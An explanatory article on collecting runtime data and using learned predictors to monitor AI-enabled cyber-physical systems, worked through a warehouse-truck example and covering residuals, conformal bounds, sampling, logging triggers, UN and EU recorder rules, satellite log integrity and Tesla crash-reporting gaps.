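# Runtime data collection and learned prediction for monitoring AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

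## What a runtime monitor does and why it needs data and predictions

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes. Driverless cars, insulin pumps, satellites and water plants are examples. NIST, the US standards institute, counts people among the interacting parts, alongside the digital, analog and physical ones (glossary entry *cyber physical systems*). Such a system is AI-enabled when a learned model, which engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules, does part of the sensing, predicting or controlling. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes cars, drones and robots that increasingly use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks best known from chatbots, to interpret scenes and plan.

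A runtime monitor is a separate program that observes an AI-enabled cyber-physical system in operation, without controlling it, and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour is abnormal or likely to become unsafe. Simple monitors are common. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh et al., 2018) gives the indicators on a car's control panel and the monitors beside hospital beds as primitive examples.

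The monitor's input is a trace, the time-ordered record of observations from one run of the system. It checks the trace against a requirement, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid. As Bartocci and colleagues explain, a trace may be too long and contain too many variables for a person to judge directly, so the monitor reduces it to a few bits or numbers that show whether the requirement was satisfied or violated, and perhaps by what margin.

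One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse at 2 m/s. A neural network turns its camera images into steering and speed commands. Ten times a second the truck logs its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a three-minute trip produces a trace of 1,800 records. One requirement might be that the distance to the nearest obstacle never falls below half a metre while the truck is moving.

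### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

Suppose the owner has tested the truck on thousands of trips and found 99% of them safe. At 300 trips a day, about three a day would still be unsafe, and the test result doesn't identify which ones. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same figure, noting that a system found safe with probability 0.99 can still produce an unsafe run. The monitor's job is to recognise unsafe runs while they are happening.

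A runtime monitor can hope to predict how a run will turn out because it has data the tester lacked about the run so far. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate this with a random process whose value must stay between 0 and 3 from time 150 to time 250. Before a run starts, the chance of success is 0.5, which gives no reason to expect either outcome. By time 100, the curve has taken a definite shape, and a learned predictor that extends it can predict with more confidence whether this run will stay within the limits.

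More testing would help the owner, but only up to a point. Engineers can sometimes check every class of scenario for a simple program or a digital circuit. For machines that act in the physical world, Bartocci and colleagues consider complete formal verification "impossible, if not meaningless", because nobody has an exact model of the surroundings. Learned components make the problem worse. Zheng and colleagues point out that a good benchmark score for one network does not show that the whole machine stays within its limits, because information can be lost at every step from sensor to network to planner to wheels.

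Runtime verification, the field that builds monitors from formal requirements, gives up completeness to be more widely applicable, according to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018). A monitor covers only the runs it observes, and usually only the beginning of each, so it supplements testing but cannot replace it.

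Monitors need predictions because of that last limit. The truck's requirement contains the word "never", so a trace can violate it at any moment but cannot satisfy it until the trip is over. Until then, the correct verdict for a trace with no violation is "inconclusive". A monitor without predictions would therefore raise its alarm only when the gap shrank to half a metre, which is too late if the truck brakes at 1 m/s² and needs two metres to stop.

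### Two uses of prediction

A monitor can use a predictor, a learned model that maps past observations to expected future ones, in two quite different ways.

In the first, the predictor forecasts the next observation and the monitor waits to see what arrives. The difference is the residual:

residual = observed value − predicted value

A large residual counts as an anomaly. This approach needs a good record of normal operation, but no advance description of dangerous behavior.

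In the second, the predictor looks further ahead, over a prediction horizon of seconds or hours, and the monitor checks whether the system will violate a requirement within that time. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) calls this predictive monitoring. Its advantage is that there is still time to act. *Predictive Monitoring and Safety Shielding for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2024) gives the example of a pump that lowers the insulin dose when it predicts a risk of low blood sugar. Feng also reports a test on city services in which the waiting time for emergencies was 20.3 seconds without a monitor, 14.9 with one that checked formal requirements, and 10.7 with one that also took account of the predictor's uncertainty.

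Anomalies and violations can each occur without the other, so it is a mistake to treat anomalies as early signs of violations. If the truck drives down an aisle towards a pallet that someone has left there, the distance readings might run 6.0, 5.8, 5.6 metres. The predictor expects 5.4 next, and the sensor reads 5.4. Every residual is zero until the truck hits the pallet. If the aisle is clear and the far wall is 5.4 metres away, a scrap of plastic film drifting past the sensor might make the reading drop to 3.0 metres for a tenth of a second before it recovers. The residual is then large, at 2.4 metres, even though nothing is wrong.

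Both cases occur in practice. Harmless anomalies can greatly outnumber real ones. For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) worked with the agency's engineers to mark 844 events in the records of two space missions. Of these, 690 were "rare nominal events" (manoeuvres, resets and calibrations), which were unusual in the data but expected or planned. On one of the missions, no algorithm accurately distinguished the nine real anomalies from the rare nominal events. The difference may not be visible in the measurements. A reset is nominal if the ground station commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did, so a monitor without the command log has little basis for telling which it is.

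Conversely, a failing run can look normal. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) tested detectors on time series, such as force and torque signals, from three industrial tasks. The detectors separated failures from good runs almost perfectly on cabling and screwing, but on polishing they reliably caught only the severe failures and missed the subtler ones. Results for robots controlled by large neural networks can be weaker still. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored between 0.54 and 0.64 at telling failing runs from successful ones on familiar tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. One of the five did better on two further tasks with a real robot, scoring 0.68 and 0.78. Unusual runs and failing runs clearly overlap, but not enough for a monitor to treat them as the same.

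Zheng and colleagues want the monitor to check, during operation, the requirements that the designers' safety argument depends on, rather than act as a free-standing anomaly detector. Somebody has to write down each of these requirements, and the quantities in it have to be observable. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, start from anomaly detection instead. They argue that nobody can list everything that might go wrong for a robot, whereas recordings of an expert doing the task define correct behavior fairly well. Harmless events, such as a fly landing on the table, also deviate from that behavior, so they use a second model to decide whether each anomaly matters. In their illustrative soldering run, this model removed false alarms but also caused a few failures to be missed.

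Running both checks on the truck seems best, because the half-metre rule covers the abandoned pallet and the residuals cover the dragging brake, the slipping wheel and other problems that no one thought to write a rule for.

### The monitor's loop on the truck

Ten times a second, the truck's monitor goes through the same steps.

The monitor first records the position, speed and distance, each with the time of measurement. The times matter because the truck, at 2 m/s, covers 20 centimetres between records, so a position reading that arrives one record late is off by 20 centimetres.

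The monitor then makes a prediction, for which simple subtraction would be enough in a straight, empty aisle. A learned predictor is useful when the truck corners, carries loads of different weights and meets people who change direction, but it can learn to handle these situations only from traces that contain them. This step needs the most data, because it requires traces from many past trips under the conditions in which the truck will work.

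The monitor then compares the prediction it made a tenth of a second ago with the new observation to get a residual. It also checks its predictions for the next second or two against the requirement to judge whether the gap will fall below half a metre. The first comparison needs only the new observation, but the second works only if the truck measures every term in the requirement. If the distance sensor cannot detect a pallet's overhanging load, the monitor will assess the wrong gap, however good its predictor is.

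To set the alarm threshold, engineers must know how large the predictor's errors tend to be. They measure this on a calibration set, which consists of traces kept out of training. Suppose the residual stays under 10 centimetres in 99% of the records in those traces. With a threshold of 10 centimetres, a healthy trip of 1,800 records would then produce about 18 false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed alarms, where the monitor doesn't detect a real problem.

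After an alarm, the truck switches to its fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour, which here means braking to a halt. Data on stopping distances determine how far ahead the predictor must forecast. The truck needs 2 metres to stop and must keep half a metre clear. If the monitor and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, that adds another 0.4 metres, so the alarm must come while the gap is at least 2.9 metres. If the truck continued at 2 m/s from that point, it would violate the requirement 1.2 seconds later. This interval between alarm and violation is the lead time. Forecasting one record ahead gives a lead time of only 0.1 seconds, so the predictor must forecast twelve records ahead, and further if the truck has a heavy load or the floor is wet.

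### From equations to learned predictors

This loop predates the learned models now used in it. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* reviewed existing methods in November 1975, including statistical tests on the prediction errors of filters. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) gives a description of the basic scheme that still holds. An engineer builds a filter on the assumption that nothing has changed or will change. The filter predicts the output from its past, the monitor subtracts the prediction from the actual output, and a residual that does not stay small suggests a failure. The applications Willsky lists include faulty sensors and actuators, electrocardiograms, and freeway traffic.

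In this tradition the prediction comes from equations. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, state what an ideal residual must do: stay at zero in the absence of a fault, whatever the ordinary disturbances, and move away from zero when a fault occurs. Their simplest example is a system that obeys dy/dt + y = u, where u is the input and y the output. The residual is then

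r = dy/dt + y − u

Here, u is the speed the truck's controller commands and y is the speed the truck reaches. In steady driving at 2 m/s, r = 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. If a dragging brake holds the truck at 1.7 m/s, r = 0 + 1.7 − 2 = −0.3, and the nonzero residual clearly shows the fault. This method depends on the right equation. Willsky calls discrepancies between the model and the actual system inevitable, and they enlarge the residual just as a fault does.

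Learned forecasters replaced the equation with a model trained on past data. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that trains a small recurrent network for each telemetry channel to predict the next value from earlier values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. The usual practice was to raise an alarm when a value left fixed limits. But 43 of the 105 anomalies collected from two missions were contextual, meaning they could be recognized only from the surrounding sequence, and fixed limits would miss most of those. Engineers on the SMAP satellite began testing the system on more than 700 channels in October 2017. It found several real anomalies, but Hundman and colleagues named its false alarms as a major obstacle to adoption.

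A learned forecaster does not by itself indicate how wrong its predictions may be, so the next step was to add an error estimate. In 2019 Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, added conformal prediction to a neural network that predicts whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a set time. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to calculate an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. The monitor could then reject the predictions most likely to be wrong, and in their experiments it rejected almost all the incorrect ones. As Cairoli and colleagues explain, such networks learn from examples labelled by a slower, exact checking program, so training them still requires a model of the system or some other way to label examples. In 2023 Lindemann and colleagues removed the need for labels with a monitor that uses only recorded runs. It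 works with any trajectory predictor and needs no retraining when the requirement being monitored changes. However, it assumes that the recorded runs and the new one come from the same distribution, which for the truck would mean the same warehouse, loads and habits.

The most recent work, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), addresses false alarms like the eighteen described earlier. It applies to systems that have a barrier certificate, a function whose values are supposed to show that the system will stay inside a safe region. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate during the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary. If the certificate is sound, the chance of any alarm during the entire run is no higher than a level the engineers choose. With that level at 1%, a truck with a sound certificate would stop unnecessarily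 on at most about one trip in a hundred.

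## Choosing what to record: signals, rates and triggers

The truck's monitor can check only what the truck records. To choose the signals, engineers list every quantity they would need to decide whether each requirement held on a given trip. They then check that the truck measures, timestamps and stores each quantity at a sufficient rate. Signal coverage is the share of these quantities that meets all of these conditions.

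Checking the half-metre rule requires the distance to the nearest obstacle, the truck's speed and the outline of the load, but the truck logs only the first two. If the load has an undetected overhang of 20 centimetres, a measured gap of 60 centimetres is really 40. The verdict is therefore reliable only on trips where the load does not overhang, and the log does not show which trips those are. Someone also has to choose the speed below which the truck counts as stationary, because a wheel sensor rarely reads exactly zero.

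Some systems measure quantities without recording them. A motor controller may measure its current a thousand times a second, use each value and discard it, although the current would reveal a dragging brake. The law also allows some gaps in the record. Under the EU rules for event data recorders in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer need not record a listed quantity if the vehicle has no sensor for it or if the sensor is not working at the time.

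A monitor that relies on a learned component's output can also miss that component's mistakes. Suppose the owner adds a second requirement, that the truck must slow to 1 m/s within three metres of a person. The only signal that distinguishes people from boxes is the output of the truck's neural network. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for a box, the log records a box, and the monitor reports that the requirement is met even if the truck doesn't slow down. The owner needs evidence that doesn't come from the network, such as radio tags on safety vests, a second sensor, or at least stored camera images that a person can check later.

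### What to log about a learned component

*Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International, justifies logging the driving software itself by noting that, without a human driver, the system may be "the only witness" of a collision.

The software and model version comes first, since an update can change how the truck drives. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a specific system configuration and lists changes to software, calibration and tools among those that can alter the risk. Without version numbers, engineers may unknowingly set the alarm threshold for the current network using prediction errors measured on traces from an older one.

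The log should record each input as the network received it, along with the time it was captured. The same survey warns that stale estimates and communication delays can invalidate the assumptions behind an action. If a good image reaches the network 0.3 seconds late, the truck has moved 60 centimetres by then, and a log taken straight from the camera would not show why the truck swerved late.

Engineers could rerun the network to recover its outputs and the confidence score for each one, but only if they had the inputs and the exact version, and the image processing, random numbers and hardware arithmetic also matched. Storing the outputs guards against a mismatch and takes little space. A steering command and a speed command take perhaps 16 bytes, compared with 100,000 for a compressed image.

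An "end-to-end" system uses one model for the whole task from perception to decision, so it offers few intermediate outputs to store. Its log may contain input images and steering commands, but nothing in between that a monitor could check. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on such systems to the UN groups that write vehicle rules. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes the groups' documents, Japan's concerns included limited visibility, poor reproducibility and difficult accident investigation.

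Human interventions are as important to record as anything the network does. If a worker presses the stop button when the truck is a metre from a rack, the trace ends with a safe stop. Unless the log includes the button press, the trip looks like good driving, and a predictor trained on it would learn that such approaches end well. Unlogged remote help has the same effect. A British paper from the same October meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes between remote termination, which disables the automated feature; fleet management, which only observes; remote assistance, where a person supplies information while the system goes on driving; and remote driving, where the person takes over. A log entry such as "operator connected" could mean any of these.

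### Sampling rate, clocks and lost records

The log shows nothing of what happens in the 20 centimetres that the truck covers between records. Suppose two successive readings of the gap are g₁ and g₂, taken T seconds apart, and the gap can change no faster than v metres per second. Then

lowest possible gap between the records = (g₁ + g₂)/2 − vT/2

With v = 2 and T = 0.1, the distance could fall to 0.45 metres between two readings of 0.55 metres, and neither record would show the violation. To rule out such missed violations, the monitor would have to require readings of at least 0.6 metres. At two records a second, it would have to require at least 1 metre and would raise false alarms in every narrow aisle. At fifty records a second, 0.52 metres would be enough.

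In March 2026 a UN working group on vehicle recorders chose a recording rate of 10 records a second rather than 2 for the next version of its event data recorder rules, according to notes on GlobalAutoRegs. Industry objected to the burden of the higher rate, while regulatory bodies wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres between records at the higher rate and 13.9 metres at the lower.

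Clock errors shift readings in time. A monitor has to correct each distance reading for its age by subtracting the distance the truck has travelled since the measurement. If a clock error makes a reading seem fresher than it is, the monitor overestimates the gap and may miss a violation, while the opposite error makes it underestimate the gap and may raise a false alarm. Clocks also drift. One that runs fast by 50 parts in a million gains 4.3 seconds a day, so a truck that has not synchronised since yesterday cannot match its log to the warehouse door's.

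The computer is most likely to drop records when it is busiest, which may be when something is going wrong. If the monitor keeps the last value, three lost records in a row leave it with a reading up to 0.4 seconds old just before the next one arrives, and the truck travels 80 centimetres in that time. Treating every missing record as a violation would avoid that danger but cause many false alarms. Filling the gap afterwards by interpolation is worse for training, because the predictor then learns from smooth motion that no sensor observed. Numbering the records adds almost no overhead and shows where any are missing.

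### Measurement error and the robot-arm experiment

Sensors are also inexact. If the truck's distance sensor may be off by 5 centimetres, a reading of 0.52 metres means the true gap could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.57 metres, which may or may not violate the 0.5-metre minimum. A monitor that raises its alarm whenever a violation is possible, at readings below 0.55, catches every violation but also stops the truck for some harmless gaps. A monitor that raises its alarm only when a violation is certain, at readings below 0.45, misses some violations.

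In September 2026, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the cautious policy in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*. They used RLola, a monitoring framework that carries measurement errors through its calculations and raises an alarm whenever a violation is possible. They monitored a simulated five-joint robot arm, sampled ten times a second, that had to stay out of a forbidden region. The simulated errors included rounding, jitter, nonlinearity and poor calibration.

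RLola represents the arm's possible positions as a zonotope, a set of the form

Z = { c + d₁g₁ + … + dₖgₖ, with every dᵢ between −1 and 1 }

Here c is the central estimate, and each g gives the direction and size of one contribution to the error. Keeping the contributions separate helps because a calibration offset shifts every reading the same way, so it cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from another. For example, if a truck sensor has an offset of up to 5 centimetres and random error of up to 2 centimetres, the change between two readings is uncertain by up to 4 centimetres. With only a combined error bound of 7 centimetres per reading, the monitor would have to allow for 14.

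Every new measurement adds terms, and the monitor's memory is finite. When the terms reach a limit, the monitor replaces the shape with a simpler one that contains it. The larger shape still covers every real violation, but it is more likely to touch the forbidden region when the arm is clear of it and cause a false alarm. At a size limit of 150, the best of four standard simplification methods gave false alarms on 29.68% of the events that should have passed, and the worst on 62.11%. Switching among the same four methods from step to step cut the rate to between 1.76% and 5.08%. The lowest rate came from a version that could look ahead in recorded data, and the best version without look-ahead reached 1.78%. No method missed a violation in about 700,000 events.

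That last result follows from how the monitor is built, and holds only while the real errors stay within the assumed bounds. A sensor that slips on its mount could break the guarantee without any sign in the data. Krsmanović and colleagues also use a monitor that never simplifies as their reference, so the rates appear to count only the false alarms added by simplifying to save memory. At ten checks a second, 1.78% still averages about one false alarm every six seconds, though they probably don't come at even intervals. The improvement from nearly 30% is nevertheless large, and it didn't require a better sensor.

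### Continuous logs, ring buffers and triggers

After choosing signals and rates, the owner must decide how much data to keep. Suppose the truck logs 50 numbers of 8 bytes each and one 100-kilobyte image, ten times a second. If it makes 300 three-minute trips a day, it produces 216 megabytes of numbers and 54 gigabytes of images daily, or about 20 terabytes of data a year.

A ring buffer is a fixed-size memory in which each new record overwrites the oldest. The last thirty seconds of images fit in 30 megabytes, however long the truck runs. A recording trigger is a rule for when to copy the buffer to permanent storage or send it to a server. Together, the buffer and trigger let a recorder save the seconds before a crash. The table assumes that triggers fire ten times a day and save 14 seconds each time.

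| Method | Images stored | Images sent per day | People in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | 54 GB a day | up to 54 GB | everyone who passes the truck |
| Ring buffer alone | 30 MB in total | none | those present in the last 30 seconds |
| Ring buffer with trigger | 140 MB a day | up to 140 MB | those present at the events |

Triggers save so much space that they are hard to avoid for images. Numeric signals can easily be recorded without a trigger, and discarding 216 megabytes of them a day saves too little space to justify losing the data.

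Privacy rules can keep out signals that engineers want. The EU recorder rules on EUR-Lex exclude location, driver information, and the date and time of the event. This protects drivers but prevents anyone from matching the record to the weather or to another machine's log. Data may also be lost if a collision cuts the power before the buffer reaches permanent storage, or if a fire destroys the storage itself. In February 2026 the UN working group agreed on wording for power and communication failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to its notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

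A deeper objection to triggers is that engineers set them to catch the dangers they already know about, so the saved data consist mostly of known dangers. If the truck saves records only after hard braking or a jolt, an overhanging pallet that brushes a rack at walking pace leaves no record. Engineers who review a month of this data find only hard braking and jolts, and conclude that these are the truck's problems. A predictor trained on the same data has no examples of the pallet brushing the rack to learn from. Tesla's crash telemetry had a similar gap, since it mostly captured crashes violent enough to fire an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner.

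Triggering on large residuals helps somewhat, because nobody has to name the danger in advance. But the truck heading for an abandoned pallet produced residuals of zero, so this trigger would miss it as well. Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's idea of danger. If the owner keeps one whole trip in a hundred, which is three a day, a fault that affects 2% of trips turns up in the sample about every 17 days. A fault that affects one trip in 10,000 would take about nine years. Random samples expose common problems that nobody expected and supply the ordinary driving data that a predictor needs for training. For rare problems, the owner still depends on triggers, a complete log of the signals that take little storage, and people who report a scraped rack soon enough for somebody to save the data.

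### The UN rules on automated driving

Negotiators have had to settle the same questions for road vehicles. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and the companion Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

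Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object, and otherwise takes effect on adoption, in late January 2027 at the earliest. By contrast, a vote establishes the companion text, and each signatory is then expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, as the US road safety agency NHTSA explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

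Vehicles under the new rules must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records time-stamped events and a detailed time series. According to the summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the events include switching the automated feature on or off, leaving the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, and fallback responses. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, adds collisions and severe failures of the driving system, its sensors or the vehicle. The time series includes the vehicle's motion and sensor information, and the system saves it only around a trigger such as a collision.

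GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the drafting group agreed in April 2026 to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, and to make the same correction in the companion text. At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in the 7 seconds before the trigger. Images from that period are enough to show whether the car reacted to a pedestrian, but not to trace a camera's gradual loss of focus over a month.

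These records suit investigators better than engineers who want to train a monitor. In TRL's example, an investigator could use them to establish that the automated system was in control, which in Great Britain would make the company behind it liable instead of the person on board. A monitor that works with residuals needs data from long stretches of normal driving. For those stretches, the mandatory store would hold little more than when the system went on and off, so a manufacturer that wants a learned monitor will have to record more than the minimum.

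Near misses are the main gap in the triggers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time-to-collision, which is the distance to the other object divided by the closing speed. Five days earlier, the industry associations OICA (vehicle makers) and CLEPA (suppliers) had filed their own position on the idea, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. By March 2026 the working group was treating near misses as a matter for the second phase of the rules. In its notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the group calls for clearer concepts and a clearer account of what such data would contribute to safety.

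The warehouse truck shows why the threshold is hard to set. When it brakes at 1 m/s² and stops the required half a metre from a rack, its time-to-collision falls to a minimum of 1 second, when it is 1 metre away and moving at 1 m/s. A trigger at 1.5 seconds would record every routine stop. A trigger at 0.9 seconds would record none of them, but it would also miss a truck that braked slightly late and stopped at 45 centimetres, too close to meet its requirement, because its time-to-collision would fall only to about 0.95 seconds.

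Data from real roads support the same conclusion. In October 2026 the Commission presented a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of human drivers. Time-to-collision separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.832, and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A score of 0.832 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. That is useful for comparing fleets, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that a trigger of this quality would record mostly normal driving.

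The heavy-vehicle dispute was about triggers that fire too readily. Lorries and buses have their own recorder rules, whose triggers include sudden deceleration, activation of a safety system and the vehicle's last stop. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA argue that all three are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive for storing time series over several months. They would accept a detected collision, together with either an optional trigger from the restraint system or a new independent one. Their complaint about reliability is plausible, since a city bus brakes hard and stops all day. But their remedy would limit the detailed record to collisions and discard the near misses that a predictive monitor most needs. Another successor group may revisit the question. A November 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs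 would have it study better trigger sensitivity and data that survive fires.

Besides recording data, manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform on the road and report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, under the in-service monitoring and reporting requirements described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A revised explanation from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, links these reports to analysis, system updates and continuous improvement. A manufacturer can report only what it finds out about, and for many occurrences that will depend on the recording triggers.

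### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is broader and much less specific. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

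Six months of the truck's numerical data would take about 39 gigabytes, and six months of its images nearly 10 terabytes. The Act sets a retention period and treats logging as part of the product, but it doesn't specify which of these data to keep. It sets no sampling rate or window around an event, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. An engineer still has to derive the signals from the requirements.

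The Act leaves road vehicles largely to vehicle-approval law. Under the 2024 text, its logging duties apply to AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. They can also apply to machinery such as the truck if the AI is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the machine. That text set the duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as water supply and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may not hold.

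### Who controls the log

All of this assumes that the log can be trusted. *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption in NASA's core Flight System, open-source satellite software used on more than 40 of the agency's missions. The software runs each function, such as navigation or the camera, as a separate application, and these applications largely log their own activity.

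Its system and performance logs are optional. They contain basic diagnostics, such as when an application starts or crashes, but not the messages between applications or the applications' access to devices. Operators on the ground do not receive these logs automatically. A separate event log reaches the ground and labels each entry with the application that sent it. But any application can have events filtered out before the system stores or transmits them, erase the local copy, and send events under another application's name.

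Vanlyssel and colleagues added their own application to NASA's spacecraft simulator and had it send a command to a device it was not supposed to control. The command had the same effect as when the proper controller sent it, and an operator could not reliably tell from the logs, telemetry and ground-station data which application had acted. They also found no protected audit record in four other open-source flight frameworks, though for those they relied mainly on documentation. The experiment began with a malicious application already on board, so it does not show how likely such an intrusion is.

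This design can weaken a monitor even without an attacker. The satellite engineers in the European Space Agency benchmark needed the command log to tell a planned reset from an anomaly, and a faulty application that suppresses or mislabels its events would remove that evidence. Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend that the framework record the requester, target and outcome of each sensitive action in a log that applications cannot alter. The equivalent on the truck is a recorder that reads steering commands directly from the wires to the motors, so that the record doesn't depend on the driving software's logs.

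## Finding out what the records miss

Even a recorder that works as designed misses whatever its triggers, sensors and radio links fail to catch, and the log does not show how much is missing. Event coverage is the share of relevant events, such as crashes or near misses, that are recorded. Condition coverage is how well the records represent the conditions the system operates in.

Suppose the warehouse truck makes 9,000 trips in a month and its log contains no collision with a rack. If the chance of a collision is p per trip, the chance of 9,000 clean trips in a row is (1 − p)^9000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/9,000. If the log catches every collision, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 3,000 ends in one. For n trips with no recorded event and an event coverage of c, the general rule is

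highest plausible event rate ≈ 3 / (c × n)

If the log records only one collision in ten, the limit rises to one trip in 300, or one collision a day for this truck. If c is unknown, the log sets no limit, because the clean log could come from a truck that rarely hits anything or from one that hits racks daily and has a recorder that misses almost every collision.

### Tesla's crash telemetry

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's cars report crashes to the company over the mobile network. These reports came largely from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, but airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. Tesla could miss even those crashes if the car had no mobile signal or the impact damaged its antenna. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot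 engaged that Tesla had not learned about through telemetry.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and these gaps reduce the crash count far more than the mileage. A car that drives through an area without signal can report its mileage later, but a car wrecked there may never report its crash. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in 100 million miles, airbags deploy in 18 of them, and only those 18 trigger a report. If two reports are lost, the company records 16 crashes, or one per 6.25 million miles, when the true rate is one per million.

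Dividing the recorded number by 0.18 would not give a reliable count of all crashes. The 18% is an average across all makes of car, and Autopilot's crashes may be more or less violent than average. It also excludes crashes that the police never learn about. Tesla cites government estimates in its account of its methods that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. About 72% of police-reported crashes in 2023 involved only property damage, so 100 reported crashes would correspond to roughly 220 actual crashes. If the police learn of every crash in which an airbag deploys, such crashes would make up about 8% of the total.

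NHTSA avoided the problem by examining crashes one at a time rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates. In 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, investigators measured how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. That is strong evidence of a defect in how Autopilot kept drivers engaged, and it does not depend on how many other crashes went unrecorded.

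Good telemetry can also make a manufacturer look less safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the crash reports it requires from manufacturers, warns that a company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it learns of more. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. Manufacturers also do not have to submit their mileage or number of vehicles, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the public counts.

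More gaps have come to light since April 2024. Claims Journal (2025) reported in August that NHTSA was investigating Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. The agency attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which Tesla said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla that October, adds that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes had not been doing so, and that faulty communication modules in the cars may have contributed. According to the letter, Tesla eventually learned of the late-reported crashes through sources that included an employee's verbal report, a customer's data privacy request and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

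Tesla also changed its published statistics in November 2025, when it released a new safety report for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable driver-assistance system, with separate figures for major and minor collisions. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the count of major collisions still depends mostly on airbags and similar devices deploying, and that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would report them. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Coverage may therefore be poor for both the mildest and the most severe crashes.

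Tesla's best reply is that it can compare its own cars with the system on and off, using the same telemetry for both. This is a good argument as far as it goes, because equal coverage cancels out:

recorded rate with system on / recorded rate with system off = (c_on × true rate on) / (c_off × true rate off)

But coverage has to be the same whether the system is on or off. If it is 15% with the system on and 20% with it off, the system will appear to cut crashes by a quarter even if it makes no difference. One reason it differs is that Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was active within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as one with the system off. Koopman also calculates that comparing Teslas with other Teslas reduces the claimed advantage on major collisions from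 5.9 times to 1.8 times, before any correction for missing data.

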